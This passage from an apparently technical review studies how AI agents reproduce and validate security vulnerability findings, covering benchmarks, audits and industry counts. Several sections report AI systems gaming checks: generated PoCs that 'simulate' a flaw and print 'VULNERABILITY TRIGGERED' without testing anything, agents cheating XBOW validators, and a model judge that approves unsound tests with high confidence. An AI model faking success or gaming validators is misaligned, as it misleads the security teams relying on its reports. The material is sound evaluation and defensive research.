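Of the 413 failures, 198 hit the $5 or 45-minute limit on all three attempts, and some of them might have succeeded with higher limits. Seven others needed Windows or macOS, which the virtual machine didn't provide.

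Building the software was the main bottleneck, and a build could fail in one run and succeed in another. One attempt failed because the agent had changed the setting that tells the system where to find programs, and a fresh attempt succeeded. During development, Ullah and colleagues also saw agents install the latest version of a package instead of the vulnerable one. A PoC would then fail because the flaw was already fixed, and a real finding would look false. A company that checks its own software can avoid many of these problems by starting every agent from a working snapshot.

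Ullah and colleagues examined 50 of CVE-Genie's reported failures and found that 12 contained a correct exploit. The agents that review the work had rejected these because the logs didn't include enough proof. If the same share holds for all 413 failures, CVE-Genie actually reproduced about 63% of the vulnerabilities, though a sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error.

A published PoC made only a small difference overall. CVE-Genie reproduced roughly 54% of the vulnerabilities that had one and 48% of those that didn't. These rates are inferred from the share of vulnerabilities without a PoC, which was about 49% of all 841 and 46% of those reproduced. The difference was much larger for flaws that let an attacker bypass a login, which often take several steps in the right order to exploit. CVE-Genie reproduced all of these flaws that had a published PoC, but only 36% of those that didn't.

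Web applications were harder still in an earlier study, *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested three agents, each with three models, on 80 vulnerabilities. The agents received the source code and the published description. The best combination, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5% of the vulnerabilities in three tries.

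Liu and colleagues also tested each stage separately, giving the agents correct results from the earlier stages. No combination set up a working application more than 39% of the time. Given a flaw's location, the best agent wrote a PoC that ran without errors in 70% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%. Such a failure is easy to mistake for a false finding, because we would also expect a PoC for a nonexistent flaw to run without errors and trigger nothing.

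The results depended heavily on how much setup the application needed. The best agent reproduced 63% of the prototype pollution flaws, which are in JavaScript libraries that need little more than installation. It reproduced none of the SQL injection flaws, which need a working database and often a login. Liu and colleagues varied the help agents received on 12 SQL injection flaws to see how much the login mattered.

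| Help with the login | Share of flaws triggered by the best agent |
|---|---|
| A person supplies a login token | 67% |
| The prompt tells the agent to log in | 50% |
| None | 8% |

A login token doesn't reveal why the exploitation agent believed the finding, so there is no reason to withhold it from the reproduction agent. The token should belong to the same kind of user as the attacker in the claim. With an administrator's token, the reproduction agent might "reproduce" something that administrators are allowed to do.

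AXE had similar trouble with access. Sajadi and colleagues analysed 25 of its failures, each of which could have several causes. In six, AXE made a wrong assumption about logins or permissions, and in five it ignored a requirement to log in or hold a certain role. In three it assumed a defence that didn't exist, and in two it declared the flaw unexploitable without looking far enough. A reproduction agent can therefore give a confident reason for rejecting a real vulnerability, and somebody should check that reason against the code.

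*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Cve2PoC, a system designed to help agents respond better to failure. After each attempt, it separately scores how well the code ran and how promising the plan of attack looks. It then repairs the code and keeps the plan if the code is at fault, or makes a new plan if the plan is. Without separate scores, an agent might spend hours perfecting a database attack on a page that never uses the database, or abandon a good plan because of a typo.

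Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages and 54.3% of 230 in a mixed set of Go, JavaScript and Python projects. On the JavaScript packages, its success rate fell to 59.7% without the part that diagnoses failures and to 53.7% without the part that plans the attack. Cve2PoC measured success with its own checker, which could accept a success message printed by the proof of concept.

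These figures aren't comparable with those for CVE-Genie, because the mixed set came with working containers and the JavaScript packages were easy to install. The environment still caused problems. In one case, Cve2PoC reached the vulnerable code on its first attempt but then failed three times because of a missing module and other setup faults. It succeeded after switching to an environment prepared in advance.

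### What happens when the program is ready to run

CyberGym measures how well agents do without these obstacles. The agent receives a program that is already built and requires no login. A tool like AddressSanitizer detects the memory error, and the PoC counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version and not the fixed one.

The best result in Wang and colleagues' paper was 22.0%, from GPT-5 on a sample of 300 tasks. Scores have risen quickly since then. An online summary of *CyberGym* results for Anthropic's models lists 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, with one attempt per task. According to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, several companies now report more than 90%.

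Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the benchmark. depthfirst found descriptions that didn't match the fix, and PoCs that triggered a different bug from the intended one. Such a PoC may have exposed a real vulnerability, but it hasn't reproduced the one in the report.

A strong agent now reproduces memory errors in programs that already run so often that its failure is good evidence against the finding. We can't assume the same for a web application with a database and three kinds of user. The older studies probably understate how well current models can reproduce vulnerabilities in such applications, but CyberGym doesn't test this.

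### Memory can pass for reproduction

Another weakness of using published vulnerabilities as benchmarks is that the model may have read about them in training. AWS ran its penetration-testing system on a newer version of CVE-Bench under three conditions.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With task hints and a grader that the agent could query after each action | 92.5% |
| Without the hints or the grader | 80% |
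| Without either, using a model trained before the benchmark's first release | 65% |

The first drop shows how much the agent relied on help it wouldn't have in practice. Some attacks produce no visible response, so the agent can't tell whether they worked without feedback from a grader. AWS removed the hints and the grader together, so we don't know which mattered more. AXE's 30% also depended on outside help, because a checking program signaled to the Strategist after each attempt whether to continue.

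AWS ran the third condition because it had seen the model rely on memory. In one test, the model recognised a web plug-in by its version number, named a published vulnerability in it and described how the attack worked. It did this before it started checking whether the target was open to that attack.

A model can remember an attack instead of working it out from the report. The attack may still work, which would show that the target is vulnerable. But nobody has published anything about a newly found vulnerability, so the model couldn't rely on memory there. The 80% may therefore overstate how well the system would do on new findings.

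The 65% figure is less certain. The replacement model may have been less capable, which would make the drop too large. Its training data may also have included descriptions of some of the vulnerabilities from before they were added to a benchmark, which would make the drop too small.

Memorization seems to matter more in some experiments than in others. Wang and colleagues compared how often four models reproduced CyberGym vulnerabilities disclosed before and after each model's training data ended, and found no significant difference for any of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reproduced 11.9% of the earlier ones and 12.5% of the later ones. A famous flaw in a plug-in may be easier to memorize than the exact bytes that crash an image reader.

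### What a failed reproduction does to the odds

Suppose an agent reports reproducing half of all real findings and, because of mistakes such as a faulty test, 5% of false ones. A success then multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 0.5/0.05, or 10. A failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, because half of real findings and 95% of false ones fail. A success is therefore much stronger evidence for a finding than a failure is against it.

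If a finding is equally likely to be real or false before the test, a successful reproduction raises the probability that it is real to 91%, and a failed one lowers it only to 34%. The next table applies the same rates to the exploitation agent's list of 18 real findings and 98 false ones.

| | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Reproduced | 9 | 4.9 | 65% |
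| Not reproduced | 9 | 93.1 | 9% |

Most of the unreproduced findings are false, but they include half of the real vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues therefore say that a failed AXE run doesn't disprove a report, and that people should still review the report. Anthropic's warning against treating unreproduced findings as false makes sense for the same reason.

The better the agent is at reproducing real findings, the more a failure suggests that a finding is false. If it reproduced 90% of real findings instead of half, a failure would divide the odds that a finding is real by about 9.5, and only 2% of the unreproduced findings would be real. A team therefore needs to know its agent's success rate on the kind of software it works with before it can interpret a failure. The team could measure this by testing the agent on old vulnerabilities from the team's records, preferably unpublished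 ones.

The experiments provide much less evidence about the 5% false confirmation rate. Nearly all used real vulnerabilities, so they can't show how often an agent "reproduces" a false one. The exception is the Letta test, where five of the nine warnings had no flaw an attacker could reach, and AXE exploited none of the five. That is encouraging, but five cases can't rule out a false confirmation rate as high as 45%.

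To interpret a failed reproduction, we need to know why it failed. Suppose 40% of the attempts in our example fail because the agent can't build the software or log in, and this happens equally often with real and false findings. These failures are not evidence for or against a finding.

| Result | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 9 | 4.9 | 65% |
| Setup or login failed | 7.2 | 39.2 | 16% |
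| The test ran properly and nothing happened | 1.8 | 53.9 | 3% |

Four-fifths of the missed vulnerabilities are in the middle row. To distinguish the last two rows, the agent has to show that its test ran, for instance by logging in and making an ordinary request that reaches the suspect code.

Trying again helps only if the cause of failure can change. In repeated runs on a set of 60 vulnerabilities, CVE-Genie kept reproducing additional ones until its seventh run, mostly because the setup sometimes worked on a later try. Using a differently built agent may also help. Wang and colleagues ran four agent frameworks with the same model. None reproduced more than 9.4% of the vulnerabilities, but together they reproduced 18.4%. If the agent lacks a login it needs, however, more attempts may fail in the same way.

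### Whether to discard unreproduced findings

A team can discard unreproduced findings, as pwnkit does, or keep the plausible ones with a label, as Cloudflare does. We can compare these policies on the same invented program, which has 20 real vulnerabilities. Suppose a person needs half an hour to read a finding and always judges it correctly.

| Policy | Findings people read | Hours | Real vulnerabilities found | Recall |
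|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard everything unreproduced | 14 | 7 | 9 | 45% |
| Keep and read everything | 116 | 58 | 18 | 90% |
| Discard only the findings whose tests ran properly | 60 | 30 | 16.2 | 81% |
| Repair the setup, run the failed tests again, then discard the rest | 23 | 12 | 15 | 75% |

Discarding everything saves 51 hours but loses half of the vulnerabilities that the exploitation agent found. That might suit a small project whose maintainers would otherwise ignore the whole list. It would be a poor choice for a bank, especially since the lost vulnerabilities would be concentrated in whatever is hardest to set up, such as the parts of a service behind a login.

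Labeling unreproduced findings and keeping them is useful only if somebody eventually reads them, and the table doesn't account for this. People soon stop reading a list that is 91% false, so in practice a team that keeps every unreproduced finding could end up with the same recall as one that discards them.

The last policy looks best here because it uses the agent's time instead of a person's. The 12 hours don't include repairing the setup, but one repair can help with many findings. If a test account lets the agent retry 46 findings, creating it is probably a better use of an engineer's afternoon than reading a dozen findings.

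Among the remaining findings, whose tests ran properly and showed nothing, about one in 31 is real, so people would spend around 15 hours reading for each vulnerability they found. That time is worth spending on a flaw that would let a stranger take over the server, but not on one that slows down a web page. A team could discard the minor findings and keep the few whose claimed effect is severe, as long as someone other than the exploitation agent has judged the severity.

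## Audits of what a successful reproduction proves

In the invented example, the reproduction agent wrongly confirmed 5% of the false findings. The real figure could be much higher if the tests are wrong. An agent can start from a clean snapshot, know nothing of the exploitation agent's reasoning, run the PoC exactly as written and get the reported crash, even though the crash is unrelated to the claimed vulnerability. Isolating the agent doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is in the PoC.

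### A crash that survived the fix

CVE-2020-1967 was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let an outsider crash a program by sending a malformed message while setting up an encrypted connection. Version 1.1.1g fixed it. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) lists it among the 71 of 102 vulnerabilities that an AI pipeline reproduced. For each one, a language model read the vulnerability's entry in the CVE catalogue and wrote a script that built the vulnerable software in containers, ran a proof-of-concept exploit and tested whether it had worked. In this case the program crashed, as described in the entry.

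In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) ran the same PoC on version 1.1.1g, which also crashed. The PoC calls one of OpenSSL's functions directly with an empty value in place of a connection, which can crash any version of the library. It never sends a malformed message, and its code contains the comment "simulate vulnerability".

Every isolated agent that replayed this PoC on the vulnerable version would have seen the crash. An agent that built its own PoC would have had to construct the malformed message and might have noticed the problem.

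Lotfi and colleagues instructed the model not to write a simulated version of the vulnerable function, and in a later step had it check its script for one. They warn that the model can still "simulate" success and that a person may need to review the code.

### From a signal to a confirmed vulnerability

Chen audited all 102 cases. A script that runs may produce no signal, such as a crash or a success message, and a signal may have some other cause than the vulnerability. Chen therefore put each signal through three checks:

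1. **Matched effect.** The signal must be the effect that the catalogue describes. Chen wrote down the expected effect for every case before running any of them.
2. **Negative control.** The signal should not appear when the input is harmless.
3. **Patched counterfactual.** The signal should disappear when the same PoC runs on the fixed version.

Suppose someone removes the length check from the company's upload code, and the 60-byte invoice now crashes the service. The matched effect would be a memory error in the parser, not just an error page. The negative control would be the same file with the correct length in its header, which the service should read normally. For the patched counterfactual, we would upload the original file to a service whose parser checks the length. That service should reject the file without crashing.

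The harmless input should differ from the attack only in the feature that is supposed to cause the failure. An empty file would be a poor control for the invoice, because the service might reject it before the parser ran.

| Question | Cases with an answer | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run produce a signal? | 87 | 34 |
| Did the signal match the described effect? | 34 | 23 |
| Was the signal absent on harmless input? | 16 | 9 |
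| Was the signal absent on the patched build? | 30 | 10 |

The totals differ because Chen worked in stages. A pilot covered 20 cases. The main stage had 87 runs, which covered the other 82 cases and repeated five from the pilot. Chen tried harmless input on 19 of the 34 signals. Seven still appeared, and three tests gave no usable result. The 30 results from patched builds include four pilot cases that are not among the 34 signals. All four persisted, so excluding them would lower the share that persisted from 67% (20 of 30) to 62% (16 of 26).

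Only two of the 34 signals passed all three checks, though the other 32 are not necessarily false. According to Chen's case-by-case results, 25 failed at least one check. The remaining seven failed none, but they are unresolved because each lacks a result from at least one control.

The two controls catch different mistakes, as we can see from the 14 signals with results from both.

| | Absent on the patched build | Persisted on the patched build |
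|---|---|---|
| Absent on harmless input | 4 | 3 |
| Appeared on harmless input | 2 | 5 |

A team that used only the negative control would have accepted three signals that persisted on the patched build, and one that used only the patched build would have accepted two that harmless input also produced. Four signals passed both controls, but two of them didn't match the described effect, which leaves the two strict confirmations.

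Signals that matched the described effect still needed the controls. When Chen tried signals on a patched build, 12 of the 17 that matched persisted, compared with four of the nine that didn't. The numbers are too small to show that matching signals are less reliable, but they give no reason to trust a crash just because it is the expected kind.

In one of the two confirmed cases, the result is sound because the fix removes exactly the behaviour that the PoC relies on. The case is a flaw in Beego, a framework for building websites, that let an attacker insert a script into a web page. Version 2.3.5 puts the attacker's text into the page unchanged, so a browser would run it, but version 2.3.6 encodes the text so that a browser only displays it.

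### What the success messages were worth

The model had written a test into each script to check whether the attack had worked. If the test passed, the script printed "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED". Chen compared these messages with the results on patched builds.

| | Message printed | No message |
|---|---|---|
| Signal absent on the patched build | 6 | 4 |
| Signal persisted on the patched build | 11 | 9 |

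If we treat the first row as the genuine cases, the scripts' oracles had a sensitivity of 60%, producing the message in six of the ten. Their specificity was 45%, with no message in nine of the 20 others. By the odds rule, the message multiplies the odds that a signal is genuine by 0.60/0.55, or about 1.09, so it was almost worthless as evidence. With only 30 cases, both percentages are very uncertain (31% to 83% for sensitivity, 26% to 66% for specificity). All 30 cases had already produced some signal, so the comparison shows how little the message adds to a signal, not how well it would distinguish cases with a signal from cases without one.

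Some oracles counted intended behaviour as an attack. One PoC for the programming language Rust deliberately causes a panic, Rust's term for a program stopping itself after an error. The script reported success on both the vulnerable and the fixed version because it counted the panic as evidence of the vulnerability. Another script printed its success message without checking anything.

Other oracles missed real attacks. For Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging library Log4j, the attack ran, but the script reported failure because it checked for a marker file that nothing had created.

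In 58 of the 102 cases, the catalogue number inside the script also differed from the one on its folder. In some of these, the test itself was for the wrong flaw. For example, one folder for a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, contained a test for a different flaw in the same library. A reproduction agent could correctly confirm the tested flaw and still attach the result to the wrong vulnerability.

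### Limits of the audit

All 102 cases come from one pipeline, and Chen warns against applying the rates to the whole field. Chen is the only author, and deciding whether a signal matches a description takes judgment. The samples are also small. Even if the 30 cases tested on patched builds were a random sample, the true share of signals that persist could be from about 49% to 81%. Lotfi and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o, and current models may make fewer of these mistakes.

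Some of the "patched" builds may have lacked the fix. For some system libraries, Chen tried to install the fix from the package archive of an old Linux release, but the archive didn't have it. A valid PoC would still work on such a build, yet Chen counts these cases as persisting. Chen doesn't report how many there were. If there were five, excluding them would leave 15 of 25 signals persisting, or 60%.

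Two other cases had the reverse problem. The supposedly vulnerable software already contained the fix, but the PoC "worked" anyway. These cases do count against the PoCs.

Chen may also be too harsh on the original study. Its list of results has a column for checks of the expected effect, and Chen concludes that nobody checked the effects because the column is negative for nearly every success. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the column records only manual checks, made when the automatic tests were not enough. They did test for the effects, though often badly. They had also listed two of Chen's 20 persisting cases as failures.

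Chen has less evidence from outside this pipeline. In a sample of 18 published AI security papers, the accompanying software completed its stated task as supplied for ten papers, and for one more after Chen installed missing components. Chen also tried the official solution to one challenge in CVE-Bench, the benchmark on which AXE reached 30%. The solution ran, but the benchmark's grader rejected it.

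### Other ways to pass for the wrong reason

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, runs AI agents on the blockchain's software. The agents have found real bugs, including one that let a remote attacker crash part of the networking code. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes three kinds of wrong pass that the foundation's security team sees repeatedly.

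In the first case, the program crashes only in a debug build, which has extra checks for developers. The debug build panics when a calculation produces a number too large for its variable. In the version that users run, the number wraps around to a small one and the program doesn't crash. The wrapped number might still cause harm later, but that is a separate claim that needs its own PoC. Reproducing the crash from a clean snapshot doesn't reveal the problem if the snapshot contains the debug build.

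In the second, the PoC manually builds an internal value that no real input could produce, because every route open to an attacker would reject the input earlier. The false OpenSSL PoC seems to be an example. Another is a test that passes a short invoice straight to the parser when the upload page rejects such files.

Tools that automatically test libraries have this problem on a large scale because they must write small programs that call the library. *FuzzAgent* (2026) found that between 94% and more than 99% of the crashes reported by three earlier tools were false positives. FuzzAgent's agents investigate each crash before reporting it, which reduced the rate to 20%. In 12 of the remaining false reports, the agent blamed the library for a mistake in the test because it had not found the library's documented rules for valid calls.

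*MASFuzzer* (2026) found 43 distinct crashes, of which 27 came from misuse of the library, such as passing an empty value. Developers can disagree about whether such a crash is a bug. The developers of the image library libtiff thought it worth guarding against such calls, while the developers of libass, which displays subtitles, thought the calling program should supply valid values.

The third wrong pass comes from formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about a program. A valid proof may establish a useless statement. For example, "no withdrawal succeeds while the balance is both above and below zero" is true of every program, because no balance can be both.

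An ordinary test can also succeed without showing that an application is vulnerable. Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, had a coding agent write tests to show that flaws in libraries endanger the applications that use them. One test called the application and got a harmless answer. It then looked up the library's version number and reported a vulnerability because the number was lower than the fixed release's. This test would pass a patched counterfactual, because it stops reporting a vulnerability once the new version is installed, but a negative control would expose it, because on the old version it reports a vulnerability whatever the input.

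Asking another model to read the results is only a weak safeguard. Kanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 each test and the log of its run and asked whether the attack had worked. Of the 152 tests, 84 demonstrated the vulnerability. The model accepted 69 of these, but also 34 of the other 68, so its approval multiplied the odds that a test was sound by only about 1.6. Its stated confidence was high every time.

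Recording which lines of the program ran helps show whether a reproduction reached the vulnerable code. *PoC-Gym* made 338 attempts at 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software, and 116 passed the checks made during the run. Recordings showed that 51 of those 116, or 44%, never reached the vulnerable code. Some had produced the expected file through a normal, permitted function instead of the flaw.

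In some attempts, the PoC also had to reach a line that a code-analysis tool had marked as suspicious. Of the PoCs that passed with this rule, 33% never reached the vulnerable code, compared with 58% of those that passed without it. The instructions also differed, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Reaching the vulnerable code is also not enough to prove a reproduction, since every ordinary invoice reaches the parser.

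### Controls for a new finding

A team can run a negative control on any finding, but a patched counterfactual needs a patch, which a new vulnerability doesn't have yet. Anthropic recommends re-running the PoC once there is a fix, to check that the fix works. The same run can also test the PoC, but only if the fix removes the claimed cause.

In the OpenSSL case, the official fix dealt with malformed messages. The PoC still worked after that fix, which showed that the PoC was false. An agent that wrote its own fix by looking at the crash would probably have made the function reject empty values. That would have stopped the crash and made the false PoC seem sound.

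Whoever writes a trial fix should therefore work from the written claim, without seeing the PoC. The program's ordinary tests should still pass with the fix applied, because blocking every upload would also stop the invoice attack.

A signal that persists after a fix doesn't always discredit the PoC. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) reports that some PoCs still crashed the patched software, possibly because the patch was incomplete or the PoC had triggered a different vulnerability. The team would have to find out which before confirming the original claim.

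### Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment

Success messages are poor evidence partly because the same model writes the attack and the test. *Ulysses* gives an example of a generated script that reports success unless the reply contains a particular error message. The mistake did no harm because the system ignores the script's report and waits for the target to connect to a separate program, the effect oracle.

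*Ulysses* runs the agent on a separate machine from the target and its oracle. The network settings stop the agent from contacting the part of the oracle that listens for the target, so the agent can't fake a connection from the target. The oracle has a test for each of eight effects, such as reading a protected file, changing a database record or gaining administrator rights. Under these tests, the system proved 10 of 25 published vulnerabilities exploitable.

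Many of these tests use a planted secret, a random string stored where an attacker shouldn't be able to look. An agent that returns the string must have reached that place, and it can't hard-code a value it has never seen. At XBOW, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues plant secrets in a server file outside the website's folder, in the database, or on an internal web server that outsiders can't reach. To test an application's own rules, a person can place one in another user's private profile.

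*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa et al., 2026) extends this idea to attacks that do more than read. To test whether an attacker can run commands, its oracle leaves a small script on the target that writes a secret into a new file, and accepts the attack only if that file appears with the right contents. To test whether an attacker can make the server send requests, it checks that the secret arrives from the target and not directly from the agent.

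Shakevsky and colleagues' system scanned 50 large open-source projects and flagged 17,574 candidates. It produced 1,212 proofs that a bug exists in code tested in isolation, and 510 proofs that an attacker gains something on a running system. The share of bugs that led to a proven attack varied widely. It was 49 of 56 in vLLM, which runs language models, and three of 180 in FreeBSD, though some of the other FreeBSD bugs may be exploitable too. The researchers chose 100 findings to review by hand and have received 12 CVE numbers so far, but they don't say how many of the 100 were wrong.

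In a conference talk on rebuilding vulnerable applications, Guillaume (2026) argues that a successful attack must change something observable on the victim's or target's side, and that a separate check must confirm the change. An HTTP 200 response is not enough, because it only means that the server handled the request. This test works well for attacks that alter data, but reading a private file may change nothing on the server, so that case needs a planted secret.

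If one exploit attempt creates a marker file and the next does nothing, an oracle that only checks whether the file exists will count both as successes. The system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) therefore deletes such markers before each attempt to run commands on the target.

When the only sign of an attack is a delay, as in XBOW's test with one-second and five-second pauses, the oracle should repeat the measurement. Suppose a busy server produces the expected difference by chance in 5% of pairs of requests. If the pairs are independent, three in a row will all show it by chance about once in 8,000 times. Slow periods can last for minutes, though, so the oracle should spread the pairs out and vary the order of the two requests.

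### Strict and lenient validators

XBOW calls these checking programs validators, and Dolan-Gavitt says that a stricter one rejects more false findings but also more real ones. To test whether an attacker can read files, a lenient validator requires a single request that returns the server's password file. A strict one requires a program that can return any requested file. A page that merely displays something like a password file could pass the lenient validator but not the strict one. But the strict validator would also reject a real flaw that exposes only one folder.

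Agents also find gaps in validators. One XBOW validator opened a web address in a browser and treated a pop-up message as a sign that the target site had run the attacker's script. It did not check what kind of address it had received. An agent supplied one that contained the script itself, so the pop-up appeared without any flaw in the site. Dolan-Gavitt describes two more such cheats and says that planted secrets are fairly robust against them.

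XBOW used its validators on web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. It attacked each application 100 times for each of several types of flaw. At the time of the talk in 2025, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers, and had about 650 more issues still to report. Dolan-Gavitt says the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending the reports.

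These results show that validators can support a large search. They don't establish the "zero false positives" in the talk's title, because the slides don't give the number of validated findings that a maintainer or human reviewer later rejected.

### What a working attack leaves undecided

A finding can pass all of these checks and still not be a vulnerability. Anthropic describes a team that scanned a large project and had a false-positive rate of 40%. The findings were reproducible, and the PoCs proved that the attacks worked, but the project's developers dismissed them because the bugs didn't fit its threat model.

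The proofs of concept worked for both accepted and rejected findings, so reproducing these findings again would not have helped. The head of security at another company told Anthropic that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

A written threat model may help. One team told Anthropic that 90% of the model's findings were exploitable when a system had a well-defined threat model. We can't attribute the whole difference to the threat model, because that team scanned different code and counted exploitable findings, while the 40% figure counts findings that developers rejected.

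Planted secrets have the same weakness. XBOW's agents often obtained them by logging in as the administrator with the default password, until the team changed the passwords. The agents did reach the secrets, but only because the testers had left the default password in place. If most customers also keep it, the maintainers might reasonably call that a vulnerability.

Developers can be wrong about their own threat models too. Shakevsky and colleagues point out that maintainers sometimes dismiss as out of scope flaws that attackers then exploit. Anyone who rejects a finding as out of scope should therefore state the assumption behind the rejection, such as "only administrators can reach this page", so that somebody can check whether it holds where the software runs.

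After a successful reproduction, the Ethereum Foundation also checks whether a real attacker could reach the flaw in a normal configuration and compares the cost of the attack with the damage it would do. Baxevanis leaves the final decision to a person.

### What an evidence package should contain

Whoever confirms a finding should provide enough evidence for someone uninvolved to repeat the test and see what it rules out. For the invoice attack, with the upload check removed, that evidence would consist of the following.

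| Item | What to include | Wrong pass it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The exact versions of the service and its libraries, and the build settings that customers get | A flaw found only in an old library or a debug build |
| Untouched source | A comparison of the tested code with the company's repository | A bug that the agent introduced |
| Clean environment | The snapshot, and every step from there to the crash | Damage or files left by an earlier attempt |
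| Stated effect | The attacker, the route in and the expected memory error, all written down before the test | A crash with another cause, or an attack outside the threat model |
| Negative control | The same file with the correct length in its header | A success message that appears on any input |
| Patched counterfactual, where a fix exists | The original file, uploaded to the fixed service | A PoC that crashes every version |
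| Repeated runs | The number of successes and attempts, for the attack and for each control | A chance failure, such as a slow reply |
| Logs | The full output of every run, including the failures | A model's mistaken summary |

The controls need repeated runs as much as the attack does. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) runs each PoC ten times on patched software, because some vulnerabilities appear only on some runs. Suppose the signal appears in three of ten attack runs and in none of ten negative control runs. If the input made no difference, all three signals would still occur in the attack runs about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. With five successes in ten attack runs and none in the control, that chance is below 2%.

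Some packages will lack an item for a good reason, most often because nobody has written a fix yet. These packages should state the reason, so that readers don't assume the finding passed a check that nobody ran.

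## Results reported by teams that run these systems

Teams that run these pipelines publish counts of how many candidates entered the pipeline, how many passed the checks and, less often, how many the recipients accepted. They rarely publish the evidence for each finding. The counts come from live searches of real software, but nobody collected them to measure what a separate checker contributes.

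### Cloudflare's counts

By June 2026, the discovery harness at Cloudflare had produced 20,799 candidate findings.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the discovery harness | 20,799 |
| Survived validation | about 12,057 |
| Total after Cloudflare added findings from another harness | 13,841 |
| Removed as duplicates | 5,442 |
| Removed as misrouted or low-risk | 1,154 |
| Sent to engineering teams | 7,245 |

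About 58% of the candidates survived validation. The other 8,742 include errors that the validator caught, but many were duplicates, were waiting for a person to reproduce them, or belonged in a different process. Cloudflare reports that the validator rejected 11%. If that rate covers all the candidates, the validator disproved about 2,300 of them, roughly a quarter of the 8,742.

The 12,057 remaining findings also represent a smaller number of separate vulnerabilities. Cloudflare pooled them with the other harness's findings and found that 39% of the pool duplicated another finding or a problem already on file.

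The number of candidates also depends on how the company sets up its hunting agents. Cloudflare tunes them to over-report and reruns any hunter that finds nothing, because an empty result often means something crashed. Another company could use the same validator with more cautious hunters and see a much higher survival rate.

The best check on the validator comes from Cloudflare's second system, which uses a different model and has information about how each service runs in production. After deduplication, it had 8,399 findings and set aside 1,154 of them (14%). Some of those were real bugs that the harness had filed against the wrong repository or that posed little risk in production, so the second system must have rejected fewer than 14% of the findings as false. But it is also an AI system, and Cloudflare doesn't say how many of the remaining 7,245 findings its engineers fixed and how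 many they dismissed.

### Why rejections fell from 40% to 11%

The validator used to reject 40% of candidates. Cloudflare attributes the drop in that rate to better context from the stage that maps the code and writes the threat model. This is plausible, since a hunter that has been told which users are trusted should file fewer pointless reports about them, but a more lenient validator would also lower the rejection rate.

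Suppose the checker accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones. If it rejects 40% of candidates, then 62.5% of the candidates must be real. The next table compares two ways the rejection rate could fall to 11%: the candidates improve while the checker stays the same, or the checker starts to accept 98% of real candidates and 74% of false ones while the mix of candidates stays the same.

| | Before | Better candidates | More lenient checker |
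|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates that are real | 62.5% | 98.8% | 62.5% |
| Candidates rejected | 40% | 11% | 11% |
| Accepted findings that are real | 94% | over 99% | 69% |

We can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the accepted findings have become almost perfect or much worse. The rate might also have changed because the validator now marks doubtful findings "Needs repro" instead of rejecting them, or because the newer repositories are easier to judge.

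Cloudflare could find out whether the candidates have improved by keeping a fixed set of findings that engineers have already judged real or false. If the current checker rejects the false ones as often as the old checker did, the candidates have improved.

### Rates without counts

Anthropic says that adding an adversarial verifier, one told to disprove each finding, roughly halved the rate of non-exploitable findings across the teams it has worked with. Requiring the verifier to build a working proof of concept as well brought the false-positive rate close to zero. This is the most direct field evidence for the method, but Anthropic doesn't say how many teams or findings this covers.

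The higher the initial share of non-exploitable findings, the better a checker must be to halve it. To cut the share from 40% to 20%, a checker has to multiply the odds that a finding is real by about 2.7. To cut it from 84% to 42%, it has to multiply those odds by more than seven. We don't know which starting share is closer to the teams' experience.

Either the "near zero" false positive rate doesn't hold for every team, or it relies on a narrow definition of a false positive. One team's developers dismissed 40% of its findings as outside the threat model, even though those findings had working PoCs.

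Another team in Anthropic's guide, a group of penetration testers, got a similar improvement without relying on a second agent. They gave the discovery agent tools to send requests to the running application, read the responses and search the traffic logs. The agent tested each candidate as it went, and its true-positive rate rose to nearly 100%. A security team that built its own test bed said after six weeks that running PoCs on live systems had helped more than anything else. Much of the benefit of adding a reproduction agent may therefore come from running the attack, whichever agent runs it.

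pwnkit says that its blind verification removes 30% to 60% of raw findings, but publishes no data behind the range. A checker that rejected findings at random could reach the same figure. Even a very good one could leave a poor list. In the invented example, 98 of 116 findings were false. If a checker removed 60% of the list without losing a single real finding, 28 false ones would remain beside the 18 real ones.

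Betz and Shah of Google say that naive AI code scanning, before any filtering, often yields true-positive rates under 7%, or more than 13 false findings for each real one. To raise the rate to 90%, later checks would have to multiply the odds that a finding is real by about 120. The best reviewing agent in the experiments on conventional scanners' alarms multiplied those odds by about 12. The same factor here would leave slightly more than half the findings false. Betz and Shah give no matching rate for Mantis, their own system, so we can't tell how much its critics and reproduction sandbox raise the true-positive rate.

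### Two pipelines that run the attack

Korda and Evron (2026) used their open-source system, OpenAnt, to search eight well-known projects in six programming languages. Their paper, also called *OpenAnt*, gives counts for every stage.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Functions in the code | 64,132 |
| Functions that outside input can reach | 2,281 |
| Classed as exposed to attack | 586 |
| Flagged as possibly vulnerable | 376 |
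| Survived a model's attempt to plan a realistic attack | 190 |
| Reproduced by running a test | 144 |

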